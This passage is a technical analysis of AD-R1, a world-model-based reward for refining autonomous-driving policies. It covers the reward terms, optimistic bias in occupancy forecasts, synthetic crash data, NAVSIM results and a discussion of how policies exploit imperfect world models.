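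The penalties also can't be compared by their weights alone, because the terms have different units. For example, a car 4.8 metres long, 2.0 metres wide and 1.6 metres high fills 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 voxels and has a footprint of 60. Each voxel of sidewalk under the car adds a penalty of 10 per grid, so driving entirely on the sidewalk adds 600 per grid. Contact with a pedestrian adds at least $20\,C_{\mathrm{base}}$. Yan and colleagues describe $C_{\mathrm{base}}$ as large but do not give its value. If it were 1, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian would be little more than the penalty for having two voxels of the car's footprint (0.32 square metres) on the sidewalk in one grid.

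These formulas do not penalize some failures. The collision term covers only moving agents such as vehicles and pedestrians. Hitting a building would probably trigger the clearance penalty, because the wall extends above the car, but hitting a traffic cone or a low barrier on the road triggers none of the six terms. The world model's synthetic training crashes include collisions with cones and barriers, so it may well predict such a collision correctly without any effect on the reward.

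The six forecast grids also cover only three seconds of driving, while NAVSIM scores four. A plan that hits a parked car after 3.8 seconds therefore gets no collision penalty in training but scores zero in the test.

### A graze, a deep overlap and a near miss

The examples below illustrate the collision term with numbers. Both cars have the dimensions given above and line up with the grid, and the pedestrian fills 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 voxels. The constants are assumed values, with $C_{\mathrm{base}}$ set to 1 and $C_{\mathrm{iou}}$ set to either 1 or 10.

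| Situation in one predicted grid | Shared voxels | IoU | Penalty if $C_{\mathrm{iou}}=1$ | Penalty if $C_{\mathrm{iou}}=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graze: the cars overlap by 0.4 m over a length of 1.2 m | 12 | 0.026 | 20.5 | 25.1 |
| Deep overlap: the front 1.6 m of the car is inside another car | 80 | 0.200 | 24.0 | 60.0 |
| A pedestrian is entirely inside the car's volume | 16 | 0.067 | 21.3 | 33.3 |
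| Near miss: the cars pass 0.4 m apart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grading helps separate colliding plans from each other. Suppose a group contains four otherwise identical plans: a deep overlap, a graze, a pass at 0.4 metres and a pass at 3 metres. A simple collision flag would give advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. With $C_{\mathrm{iou}}=10$, AD-R1's collision term gives −1.57, −0.16, 0.87 and 0.87. Training then discourages the deep overlap much more than the graze, but reinforces the narrow pass as much as the wide one.

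Overlap is a poor measure of severity when the objects differ in size. The pedestrian in the table is completely inside the car, but the IoU is only 0.067, the maximum for a pedestrian of that size, because a person fills a small part of the combined volume. Two cars reach the same value when one is about 0.6 metres into the other.

The formula also ignores speed, so for the same overlap in one grid, a bump at 5 km/h gets the same penalty as a crash at 50 km/h. Because penalties are summed over time, a slow collision can even get a larger total penalty than a fast one. A car that creeps into a stopped vehicle just after the one-second mark still overlaps it in the four remaining grids, so it gets the fixed penalty four times. A car travelling at 50 km/h passes through a standing pedestrian in about 0.4 seconds if neither is deflected, which is how the synthetic crashes portray collisions.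 The predicted grids are half a second apart, so about one such crash in five would fall between two grids and get no penalty. The simulation in *NAVSIM* reduces this problem by running at ten steps per second.

A voxel size of 0.4 metres also makes it hard to distinguish a collision from a near miss. Two cars that pass 10 centimetres apart may both extend into the same voxel, and if the reward function assigns that voxel to both, it registers a collision.

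All these calculations depend on the predicted grids being correct. AD-R1's world model builds on an earlier occupancy model, I²-World. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Bae and Kim, 2026) tested I²-World on trajectories that the recorded car did not take. Bae and Kim altered the speed or curvature of the drive in 150 recorded scenes and compared each forecast with the recorded future as it would look from the car's new position. The standard accuracy measure is the IoU between predicted and true voxels, averaged over object classes. I²-World scored 34.8% on trajectories similar to common ones in its training data and 23.1% on highly unusual ones. Simply shifting the last observed grid to the car's new position, with no learned forecast, scored 35.9% on the unusual trajectories.

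Bae and Kim did not test AD-R1's retrained version, which was trained on many unusual trajectories. Their test also assumes that other road users don't react, which favours the simple shift. The result still matters for a reward that counts individual voxels, because plans far from normal driving are the most likely to incur penalties, and I²-World's grids are least accurate for those plans.

### Dense among failures, sparse among safe plans

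When every plan in a group stays on the road and touches nothing, the collision and off-road terms are zero for all of them. The clearance term is also zero unless the car passes close beneath a structure. The surface stability term is close to zero. Even on a 5% slope, the road rises only 24 centimetres over the length of the car, which is less than one voxel. The variance in height is therefore at most 0.04 square metres per grid, and the total penalty over six grids is at most about half a point. A 15-centimetre kerb may not appear in the grid's heights.

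The remaining terms, progress and speed, can be computed from the planned path, the route and the speed limit, without a forecast. These terms make AD-R1's reward dense in quiet scenes, so a few lines of code could provide the same density there without a world model.

The forecast matters when at least one plan fails. AD-R1 then ranks the failures by severity, using the number of voxels and grids involved, even if every plan in the group fails. NAVSIM's own PDMS cannot do this. If eight plans all leave the road, each gets a PDMS of 0, whereas AD-R1 would favour the plan with the fewest voxels over the sidewalk.

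The reward has no penalty for near misses, so the progress term can make a closer pass score higher. Suppose one plan passes a cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare and covers 25 metres, while another leaves 1.4 metres and covers 24. The first gets the higher reward as long as both speeds are about equally close to the target. GRPO rescales the difference, so the narrow pass can receive a full-sized positive update.

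*WorldRFT* (2025) has the same limitation. It measures the distance between the car's bounding box and those of nearby agents, but penalizes the policy only when the distance is negative, meaning that the boxes overlap. However, it assigns rewards to individual points along the path, which shows the policy where the overlap occurs. AD-R1 adds up all six grids and gives the whole path one advantage, so it discards the timing information in its forecast.

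A reward that includes distance is easy to write. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, present a system called CoPhy, which predicts a labelled map of the scene from above instead of a 3D grid. Like AD-R1, it checks the car's footprint against the forecast, but one of its reward terms is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}-5}{2}\right),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to another road user in metres and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The cyclist passed at 0.4 metres gives 0.09 and the one passed at 1.4 metres gives 0.14. After weighting, the difference is only 0.02 points on a scale where avoiding a collision is worth 1, but it is enough for GRPO to rank two otherwise equal plans.

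In CoPhy, training with this set of physical rewards raised PDMS from 88.9 to 90.7. The time-to-collision subscore, which penalizes near misses, rose from 94.5 to 95.8. With AD-R1, DiffusionDrive's time-to-collision subscore went from 94.7 to 94.6. The formulas would lead us to expect this difference, but the distance term may not fully explain it because CoPhy also uses a different policy and world model.

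### Results on NAVSIM

Yan and colleagues evaluated the refined policies on NAVSIM. The table also includes ReCogDrive's own reinforcement learning, which uses PDMS directly as the reward.

| Policy | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, imitation only | 98.2 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 82.2 | 88.1 |
| DiffusionDrive with AD-R1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
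| ReCogDrive, imitation only | 98.1 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 80.9 | 86.5 |
| ReCogDrive with its own reinforcement learning | 97.9 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| ReCogDrive with AD-R1 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 |

DiffusionDrive gained 1.7 points. The largest changes were in progress and staying on the road, while the collision subscore rose by only 0.3. This fits a reward that encourages progress in every scene but encourages avoiding collisions only in scenes where some sampled plan collides.

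In a separate table, Yan and colleagues give DiffusionDrive's collision rate as 1.8% before refinement and 1.6% after. They call the change meaningful because the original policy was already good. On NAVSIM's roughly 12,000 test scenes, that is about 24 fewer collisions. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.17 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a change of 0.2. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both policies drove the same scenes, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate by how much.

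The evidence from ReCogDrive is stronger. AD-R1 started from the imitation-trained policy and raised PDMS by 5.4 points, compared with 4.3 for ReCogDrive's own reinforcement learning. This is surprising because ReCogDrive's method trains on the same formula as the test and AD-R1 does not. The grading of failures described above may be one reason, since it lets AD-R1 learn from groups in which every plan has a PDMS of zero. The subscores are compatible with this explanation, as AD-R1 did better on collisions and on staying on the road, and almost the same on progress and time to collision.

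But the reward isn't the only difference in this comparison. Different teams trained the two policies and may have used different group sizes, learning rates or other settings. Li and colleagues reported a PDMS of 89.6 in June 2025, after reinforcement learning had added 2.8 points, so the 90.8 in Yan and colleagues' table presumably comes from a later version of the baseline.

Group size does not explain the improvement. ReCogDrive's collision subscore rose by 0.6 points, twice as much as DiffusionDrive's, even though ReCogDrive trained with groups of 8, which contain a colliding plan much less often than groups of 64.

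The world model learned mainly from nuScenes, a data set separate from the recordings behind NAVSIM, but its rewards improved the policies on NAVSIM's scenes. NAVSIM only replays how other road users moved, so it remains unclear whether the rewards would help in traffic that reacts to the car.

### Removing parts of the reward

Yan and colleagues also retrained DiffusionDrive with parts of the reward removed.

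| Training of DiffusionDrive | PDMS | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.1 | 1.8% |
| Full AD-R1 reward | 89.8 | 1.6% |
| Without collision, off-road and clearance terms | 88.5 | 1.8% |
| Without surface stability | 87.6 | 1.8% |
| Without progress and speed terms | 76.8 | 2.0% |

Without the three safety terms, the policy still scored 0.4 points above the imitation-trained version and did not collide more often. The safety terms therefore account for 1.3 of the 1.7 points gained. The penalty for moving away from the original policy may have kept collisions from rising when the rest of the reward favoured going faster.

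Removing the progress and speed terms from the reward lowered the score by far the most, from 88.1 to 76.8. A policy that is penalized for failures but not rewarded for progress can earn a high reward by barely moving. If lost progress caused the entire drop, the progress subscore must have fallen by nearly 30 points. Collisions also rose slightly. Yan and colleagues suggest that an agent without a goal may behave unpredictably or linger in dangerous places. Another possible explanation is that the traffic is replayed, so a car that crawls through a junction can be in the path of recorded vehicles that will not brake for it. The rise is also small enough to be noise.

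GRPO's rescaling could have made the problem worse. Without progress and speed in the reward, the plans in a quiet scene differ only in surface stability. After rescaling, a tiny difference in predicted road height, or a one-voxel error, would determine the whole update.

The result for surface stability is harder to explain. Removing this term lowered the score by 2.2 points, leaving the policy below its starting score. Yan and colleagues attribute this to jerky driving, but the term measures the height of the road, so a jerky ride on a flat street would not affect it. The term is also small, adding at most half a point to the reward on a gentle slope, while each extra metre of progress adds a full point if the reward measures distance in metres. Either the implementation scales the terms in a way that the formulas do not show, or scores vary considerably between training runs.

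Such variation would matter for the comparison that most directly tests the occupancy-based terms. With the retrained world model in place, PDMS was 89.3 before Yan and colleagues added what they call 4D rewards and 89.8 afterwards. They do not say which reward they used to get 89.3, so the 0.5-point gain is over an unspecified alternative. The gain is also smaller than the 1.1-point spread between TransFuser's training runs, and Yan and colleagues report no comparable spread for AD-R1.

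The study never trains a policy on a sparse collision signal alone. The run without progress and speed terms comes closest, but it still uses graded overlaps, off-road counts and road heights, and its low score probably reflects the missing incentive to move. A direct test would keep the world model, the progress terms and the group size fixed, and replace the graded penalties with a single flag for each plan that collides. Without that test, it is unclear whether the gains come from the grading, from imagining the outcomes of plans nobody drove, or simply from adding a round of reinforcement learning.

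## How AD-R1's world model first hid danger, and how it was retrained

AD-R1's penalties work only if the predicted grids contain the obstacle the car is about to hit. When Yan and colleagues refined DiffusionDrive with an existing occupancy model, I²-World, the policy's PDMS fell from 88.1 to 85.3. They attribute the fall to optimistic bias, a world model's tendency to predict a safe future for an unsafe trajectory. After they retrained the model partly on synthetic crashes, refining the policy with it raised the score.

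### Optimistic bias

If a planned path leads into a pedestrian or onto a lawn, a biased model may predict grids in which the pedestrian has vanished or the grass has become road. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an unsafe path crosses the planted strip in the middle of a road, and an occupancy model called DOME predicts a future without the strip. A model can also keep the obstacle but move the car, predicting a swerve when the planned path goes straight.

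Yan and colleagues blame the training data, which contain almost no failures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), which adds real accident footage to the training data, gives the same explanation. The lack of crashes explains why the model is unreliable on such paths, but not why it errs towards predicting safe outcomes. It probably does so because a recorded path covers the next few seconds of driving, and so includes the driver's reaction to whatever happened in that time.

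Suppose a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps into the road in 10% of cases. Drivers keep their speed in 1% of those cases and in 99% of the cases where the pedestrian stays put. Among the recordings in which the driver kept speed, the share with a pedestrian in the road is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.01}{0.1\times0.01+0.9\times0.99}\approx 0.11\%.$$

A model that learned these recordings perfectly would predict a 0.11% chance of meeting the pedestrian if the car keeps its speed. But the policy chooses its plan before anyone knows what the pedestrian will do, so the true chance is 10%, about 90 times higher. More recordings of careful drivers would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

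Adding more varied paths doesn't help if they are all safe. In *DOME*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the car drives more or less straight in about 87% of nuScenes training scenes, so they generated extra paths through the same streets. They first removed moving objects from the scenes and kept the new paths on drivable road, so none of the extra examples could show a collision with traffic or a car leaving the road.

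The bias is only a tendency. In *I²-World*, Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025) show their model predicting a collision with a truck when commanded to turn right. *COME* (2025) shows DOME abruptly losing objects in ordinary forecasting, so a missing obstacle doesn't prove that the unsafe path caused the error.

An earlier paper, *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022), uses a similar name for a different problem, in which planners judge an action by its best possible outcome. In its example, one action is equally likely to earn 10 or −10, and another is equally likely to earn 6 or 4. A planner that searches for the highest return picks the first action, although it averages 0 and the second averages 5. The forecasts are correct but the planner misuses them, whereas in AD-R1 the forecast itself is wrong.

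### From a false forecast to a positive update

In this example, a pedestrian is standing in the lane and the policy samples four plans. Each metre of progress adds one point, and hitting the pedestrian subtracts 21.3, the penalty calculated earlier for contact in one grid. The example leaves out the other reward terms.

| Plan | Progress | Reward if the forecast is correct | Advantage | Reward if the pedestrian vanishes | Advantage |
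|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian | 25 m | 3.7 | −1.53 | 25 | 1.40 |
| Steers around | 20 m | 20 | 1.17 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Slows and stops just short | 16 m | 16 | 0.51 | 16 | −0.47 |
| Brakes hard | 12 m | 12 | −0.15 | 12 | −1.30 |

Because the pedestrian is missing from the predicted grids, the reward function detects no overlap and applies no collision penalty. The first plan still gets its 25 points for progress, well above the group's mean of 18.25. GRPO gives it the largest positive advantage, so training makes it more probable. The wrong forecast also changes the update for every other plan in the group. Hard braking now gets the largest negative advantage, even though its own forecast was fine.

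The policy then samples the dangerous plan more often and receives the same false reward each time. Training includes no actual collisions that could correct this error. The penalty for moving away from the original policy limits the damage but doesn't reverse it.

A reward based only on collisions would do less harm here, even if computed from the same false forecast. All four plans would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from the scene. With the denser reward, which also counts progress, the plan that ignores the pedestrian scores highest because it covers the most ground and the collision penalty has disappeared.

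The 2.8-point fall from 88.1 to 85.3 fits this account and is larger than the 1.1-point spread between TransFuser's training runs. But Yan and colleagues report only the total score for this run, so it is unclear whether the policy collided more, left the road more or lost points elsewhere. They also don't report whether the imagined reward rose while PDMS fell. Such a rise would directly show model exploitation, in which a policy scores better in the learned model while doing worse in reality.

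Bae and Kim's test showed that I²-World is also inaccurate on unusual paths, and errors that aren't biased towards safe outcomes could mislead a policy too. The results after Yan and colleagues added failures are better evidence that the lack of them caused the fall.

### Making crashes out of safe recordings

AD-R1 uses a method called Counterfactual Synthesis to turn nuScenes recordings of safe driving into clips of failures. Of the 1,800 clips made this way, 40% show the car colliding with a vehicle or pedestrian, 30% show it hitting a static object such as a barrier, traffic cone or building, and 30% show it leaving the road.

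A program first picks a target for the car to reach. For an off-road clip, the target lies just outside the nearest edge of the drivable area. For a static collision, it is a nearby object. For a collision with a moving road user, it is where that road user would be if they kept a constant speed and direction.

The program then bends the car's path towards the target. At future step $k$ of $K$, the new position is

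$$\mathbf p_{t+k}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\mathbf p^{(k)}_{\mathrm{inertial}}+\gamma_k\,\mathbf p^{(k)}_{\mathrm{intercept}},\qquad \gamma_k=\left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^2.$$

The inertial position is where the car would be if it kept moving as before, and the intercept position is on a straight path to the target. Suppose the target is 3 metres to the right of the car's current line and the clip lasts six half-second steps.

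| Time | Weight on the target, $\gamma_k$ | Distance from the original line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.03 | 0.01 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.11 | 0.11 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.25 | 0.38 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.44 | 0.89 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.69 | 1.74 m |
| 3.0 s | 1.00 | 3.00 m |

For the first half of the clip, the car stays within one voxel's width of its original path. Yan and colleagues chose this shape to resemble a gradual drift or loss of control rather than an unrealistically sharp turn.

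The clip also needs a future for the model to learn from. The recording already contains one, but as measured around the car's original position. For each voxel $\mathbf v'$ in a grid centred on the new position, the program looks up the same place in the recorded grid:

$$\mathcal O'_{t+k}(\mathbf v')=\mathcal O_{t+k}\big(\mathbf T_k(\mathbf v')\big).$$

Here $\mathcal O_{t+k}$ is the recorded grid and $\mathbf T_k$ is the shift and rotation between the two positions. If the new path puts the car where a parked van stands, the van appears inside the car's volume in the new grid. The clip contains no crash physics, so the car passes through the van without moving or deforming it, but this is enough for a reward based on overlapping voxels.

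The method for moving collisions is inconsistent because the program aims the car at where a cyclist would be at constant speed, but the re-projected grid shows where the cyclist actually went. Suppose a cyclist is travelling at 5 metres per second when the clip starts but averages only 3 over the next three seconds. The car then arrives 6 metres ahead of the cyclist, and a clip intended as a collision shows a near miss. The grid is still a valid training example for the world model, but unless a filter removes such clips, fewer than 40% of the clips contain a moving collision.

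During training, 20% of samples come from the synthetic pool and 80% from ordinary recordings. Gu and colleagues count 700 scenes of about 40 frames each in the nuScenes training set, which gives roughly 22,000 possible ten-frame clips. Each synthetic clip therefore comes up about three times as often as each real one.

### Gating and the fidelity loss

Yan and colleagues made two further changes to the model. Trajectory-aware gating draws the planned path as a mask on a map of the scene. A small network converts the mask into a weight between 0 and 1 for each location, and the model multiplies its internal scene features by these weights:

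$$\mathcal F_{\mathrm{gated}}=\mathcal F_{\mathrm{scene}}\odot\mathcal A_{\mathrm{traj}}.$$

The gate is meant to preserve information along the path, so that the model is less likely to drop an obstacle there. Because its weights can't exceed 1, the gate can emphasise the path only by weakening everything else. This might hurt forecasts of road users who start outside the path and cross it later, such as a cyclist approaching from a side street.

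The fidelity loss deals with the predicted car that swerves. It locates the centre of the voxels that the model labels as the car, $\hat p^{\,t+k}_{\mathrm{ego}}$, and penalizes its squared distance from the planned position:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{fidelity}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big\|\hat p^{\,t+k}_{\mathrm{ego}}-p^{\,t+k}_{\mathrm{ego}}\big\|_2^2.$$

The weights $w_k$ set how much each time step counts. If the plan puts the car 3 metres to the right and the forecast puts it 1 metre to the right, the penalty for that step is 4 times the weight. This loss constrains only the car, so a forecast that puts the car in the right place but leaves out the pedestrian gets no penalty. The model still has to learn from the synthetic clips to keep the obstacle in its forecast.

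### The Risk Foreseeing Benchmark

Yan and colleagues built the Risk Foreseeing Benchmark to measure optimistic bias, using a separate set of 450 three-second clips in which every path is unsafe. It compares predicted and reference voxels with three measures based on intersection over union (IoU). The first covers the whole scene and is averaged over object classes. The second, failure IoU, covers only occupied voxels in a region around the car's path. The third covers each of the other road users individually.

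| World model | Whole scene (%) | Failure IoU (%) | Other road users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.01 | 14.21 | 8.75 |
| I²-World | 30.91 | 21.44 | 14.21 |
| AD-R1's retrained model | 40.21 | 45.91 | 25.10 |

On ordinary driving, Liao and colleagues report a whole-scene score of 39.73 for I²-World, and Gu and colleagues report 27.10 for DOME. Both models score about 22% lower than that on the unsafe clips, although the comparison is rough because the clips differ. The retrained model's failure IoU is more than twice I²-World's.

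A low failure IoU can mean that the forecast misplaced the obstacle rather than erased it. If the only object in the region is a car 12 voxels long, a forecast that places it 1.6 metres too far forward scores 50%, and one that places it 3.2 metres too far forward scores 20%, close to I²-World's average. Either forecast might still lead the reward to register a collision. A more direct measure would be the share of the 450 unsafe paths for which each model's forecast triggers a penalty, but Yan and colleagues do not report it. The last column also matters because the collision penalty depends on where other road users are. Even after retraining, their predicted and reference shapes overlap by only a quarter on average.

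The benchmark favours the retrained model because its clips come from the same kind of synthesis as the training clips. DOME and I²-World had not been trained on paths with this bend, or on a car passing through a wall. Some of the gain may come from learning how the program makes failures, and it's unclear how much of it would carry over to a driving policy's mistakes. Bae and Kim's baseline of shifting the last observed grid, which beat I²-World on unusual paths, would have been a useful comparison because it would keep any parked van in the scene.

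The benchmark also has no safe paths, so it can't measure false alarms. A model that put an obstacle in front of every car could ruin a reward function by discouraging good plans. *Jev with Foresight* (2026), which tests a different kind of driving world model on recorded traffic, reports both missed dangers and false alarms. Its model detected 93% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10% of safe ones. A baseline that assumed everyone keeps a constant velocity detected about as many dangerous actions but raised false alarms for 17% of safe ones.

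Counterfactual Synthesis could plausibly cause false alarms. Every synthetic path is designed to end in failure, so the model could learn to associate drifting off line with an imminent collision. A policy that drifts slightly to give a cyclist more room would then lose reward. Adding safe paths with the same kind of bend would break this association.

### What the synthetic failures contributed

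Yan and colleagues refined DiffusionDrive again after each change.

| Refinement of DiffusionDrive | Whole-scene IoU on unsafe clips (%) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.1 |
| With I²-World | 30.91 | 85.3 |
| Adding synthetic failures | 37.22 | 89.1 |
| Adding gating and the fidelity loss | 40.21 | 89.3 |
| Adding the 4D rewards | 40.21 | 89.8 |

The synthetic failures account for 3.8 of the 4.5 points between the worst and best refined policies. Of those, 2.8 only undo the harm from the original model, and the other 1.0 is an improvement over no refinement. Gating and the fidelity loss added 0.2 points, which is small enough to be chance, although they improved the forecasts by 3 points.

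The share of synthetic data also made a large difference.

| Real to synthetic samples | PDMS | Whole-scene IoU (%) | Failure IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 85.3 | 21.01 | 14.21 |
| 90:10 | 88.2 | 35.40 | 38.12 |
| 80:20 | 89.8 | 40.21 | 45.91 |
| 50:50 | 87.4 | 38.50 | 46.10 |

The first row of Yan and colleagues' table seems to mix results from two models. Its accuracy figures are identical to DOME's on the benchmark, while its PDMS matches the run with I²-World. If I²-World is the right baseline, the accuracy figures should be 30.91 and 21.44, and the first 10% of synthetic data improved the forecasts much less than it appears to in the table. The 80:20 row's PDMS of 89.8 also includes the effects of gating, the fidelity loss and the 4D rewards, so its difference from the first row can't be attributed to the data alone.

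With 10% synthetic data, refinement barely changed the policy's score. With 50%, the policy ended 0.7 points below its starting score, even though this world model had the highest failure IoU of all. Better forecasts of failures therefore don't guarantee a better policy. Yan and colleagues explain that the synthetic physics is only approximate and that too much synthetic data degrades the world model's general forecasts. More false alarms could also explain the drop. Only the 80:20 mix clearly improved on the original policy, and its benefit may be slightly overstated because it was chosen as the best of three ratios by PDMS.

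Evidence from another system supports the basic idea. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a video world model on real driving plus 88,000 clips from CARLA, some of them from an agent that steered and changed speed at random. The model then chose between two policies' plans in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. The policies alone scored 47.7 and 47.2. Choosing with ReSim gave 74.1, compared with 69.7 when its training left out the CARLA clips and 59.2 with Vista, an earlier world model. Averaging the two plans, which needs no world model, gave 66.8, better than choosing with Vista. The test scenes came from recordings, not from the program that made the training failures, so the test avoids the main weakness of AD-R1's benchmark. But ReSim only selected finished plans in this test, and a policy trained against it would have had more opportunity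 to exploit its errors.

### Traffic that never reacts

In a re-projected clip, every other road user follows the recorded path. If the synthetic car drifts in front of a van, the van drives on as if the lane were empty. A real driver might have braked, so the model may learn to predict a collision that would not have happened. A policy trained on such forecasts could become too timid about merging, where drivers normally rely on others to make room.

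*SimScale* (2025) also changes the car's path in recorded scenes, but it moves the other vehicles with a car-following model that responds to the car. In *CausalDrive* (2026), later work by AD-R1's first author, other traffic reacts within a learned world model. DiffusionDrive scored a PDMS of 90.7 after refinement in that model, compared with 89.8 for AD-R1. The two systems differ in many other ways, and NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so the higher score is weak evidence that reactive traffic helped.

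Assuming that other drivers keep to their recorded paths is easier to defend over short periods. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, but only for about a second after the car changes its action, because drivers take about that long to respond. AD-R1's clips last three seconds. The gradual bend helps somewhat, since a car that is still within 0.4 metres of its line after 1.5 seconds gives other drivers little to react to until late in the clip. A policy's own plans may be less gradual, and if a plan cuts in immediately, the driver behind has most of the three seconds to brake.

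### Predicting an action's effect and replaying an event

Zhang and colleagues' main argument is about the word "counterfactual". Suppose a recording shows a car coming out of a side street, and someone asks what would have happened if the recording car had driven faster. The other car would still have come out, at least in the first second or so. A world model that receives only the earlier frames and the faster path may lack the information to predict this, and can produce a plausible future in which no car comes out.

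They write the two quantities as

$$p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^{+})\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(Y\mid H,a').$$

$H$ is the history before the change, $a'$ is the alternative action, $Y$ is the resulting video and $F^{+}$ is the recording after $H$ ends. The counterfactual, on the left, is computed by using $F^{+}$ to infer what kind of situation this was and then changing the car's action. The usual output of a world model, on the right, which Zhang and colleagues call direct prediction, does not depend on $F^{+}$.

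They tested the difference in CARLA, which can run the same scene repeatedly. In each of their 186 cases, another vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. They ran each case once with the original driving, once with the car's speed changed, and once with the changed speed but without the event. Two video world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, then predicted one second of video for the changed speed. A score based on image features is 0 if the prediction matches the changed-speed run without the event and 1 if it matches the changed-speed run with the event.

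| World model | Direct prediction | With the recorded continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Direct predictions were closer to the version in which nothing happened. For the second column, Zhang and colleagues estimated the depth of each pixel in the recorded continuation, moved the pixels to where the car's camera would have been, and let the same world model fill the gaps. They did not retrain either model. A simpler version of the method scored only 0.40 and 0.41 when it used recorded frames from half a second earlier, so the gain came from evidence about the right moment, not just from using real pixels. Neither model had trained on CARLA's artificial images, which may have lowered the scores for direct predictions.

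AD-R1 uses both counterfactual and direct prediction, at different stages. It makes its synthetic training clips by moving the recorded future to a new viewpoint, much as Zhang and colleagues do, so the clips are counterfactuals as long as nobody would have reacted. During refinement, the world model receives only the past two seconds and a plan, so the imagined reward comes from direct prediction even when a recording of what happened next exists.

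The policy also has to choose without knowing what comes next, so this isn't automatically a flaw. If a waiting van pulls out in one of ten similar scenes, a useful set of forecasts would show it pulling out about a tenth of the time. I²-World's forecaster trains on squared error, which favours an average of the possible futures, in which the van may never clearly pull out. Keeping speed would then earn too much reward in all ten scenes. NAVSIM's replay includes the van pulling out in the one scene where it did, so a policy trained on replayed scenes would meet it at roughly the right rate, though the van would never brake for the policy's car.

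## A proof that imperfect world models can be exploited

Training reinforces whatever scores well in a world model, including behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. In an early example from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an agent in a shooting game found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) later proved that almost every imperfect model can be exploited in this way, under conditions that a driving policy only partly meets.

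### Monsters that never fire

In the game, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a world model on them. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second network predicted a probability distribution for the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model and tested it in the real game.

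In early experiments the controller sometimes moved so that no monster in the model ever fired. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller received the model's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. AD-R1's policy has no access to its world model's hidden state and can affect the forecast only through the path it proposes.

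Their remedy was to make the model more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often it samples unlikely futures. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game. The table gives the average survival time and its standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
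| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the model and no better than random play in the game. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model don't fire whatever the agent does, because the model never samples futures that contain fireballs. Almost every policy then survives to the end, so the controller has nothing to learn from. The gap between model and game is therefore not mainly the result of clever exploitation.

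At a temperature of 1.15, the noise made the model harder than the real game, and the controller did better in reality than in training. More noise lowered the average result but also made the results less variable. Finding the best temperature required testing the controller in the real environment, which is easy for a computer game but much harder for a car.

The problem persists with larger models. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned video model, describes prediction errors that accumulate over a rollout until the policy can exploit them. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports that such errors bias the reward and destabilise training. Its method gives less weight in GRPO to actions whose predicted outcomes look unreliable.

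### Two policies in reversed order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitation by comparing two policies. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$, meaning the total discounted reward it earns on average when the transition model $\mathcal T$ determines what happens after each action. Take $\mathcal T$ to be reality and $\mathcal T'$ a learned world model. The pair is exploitable if the set of policies under consideration contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

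$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal T}(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi')>J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

So $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better in the model. The reward function is the same in both, so the rankings differ only because of the forecasts.

The vanishing pedestrian in the earlier example fits this definition, because steering around the pedestrian was better in reality and keeping speed was better in the model. A model can be badly wrong without being exploitable. If it halved the value of every policy, the policies would keep the same ranking and training would still favour the right ones.

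Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any two models are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset, provided that neither model is trivial and the two are not equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value in it, as was nearly the case in the shooting game at a temperature of 0.1. Two models are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order, ties included. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

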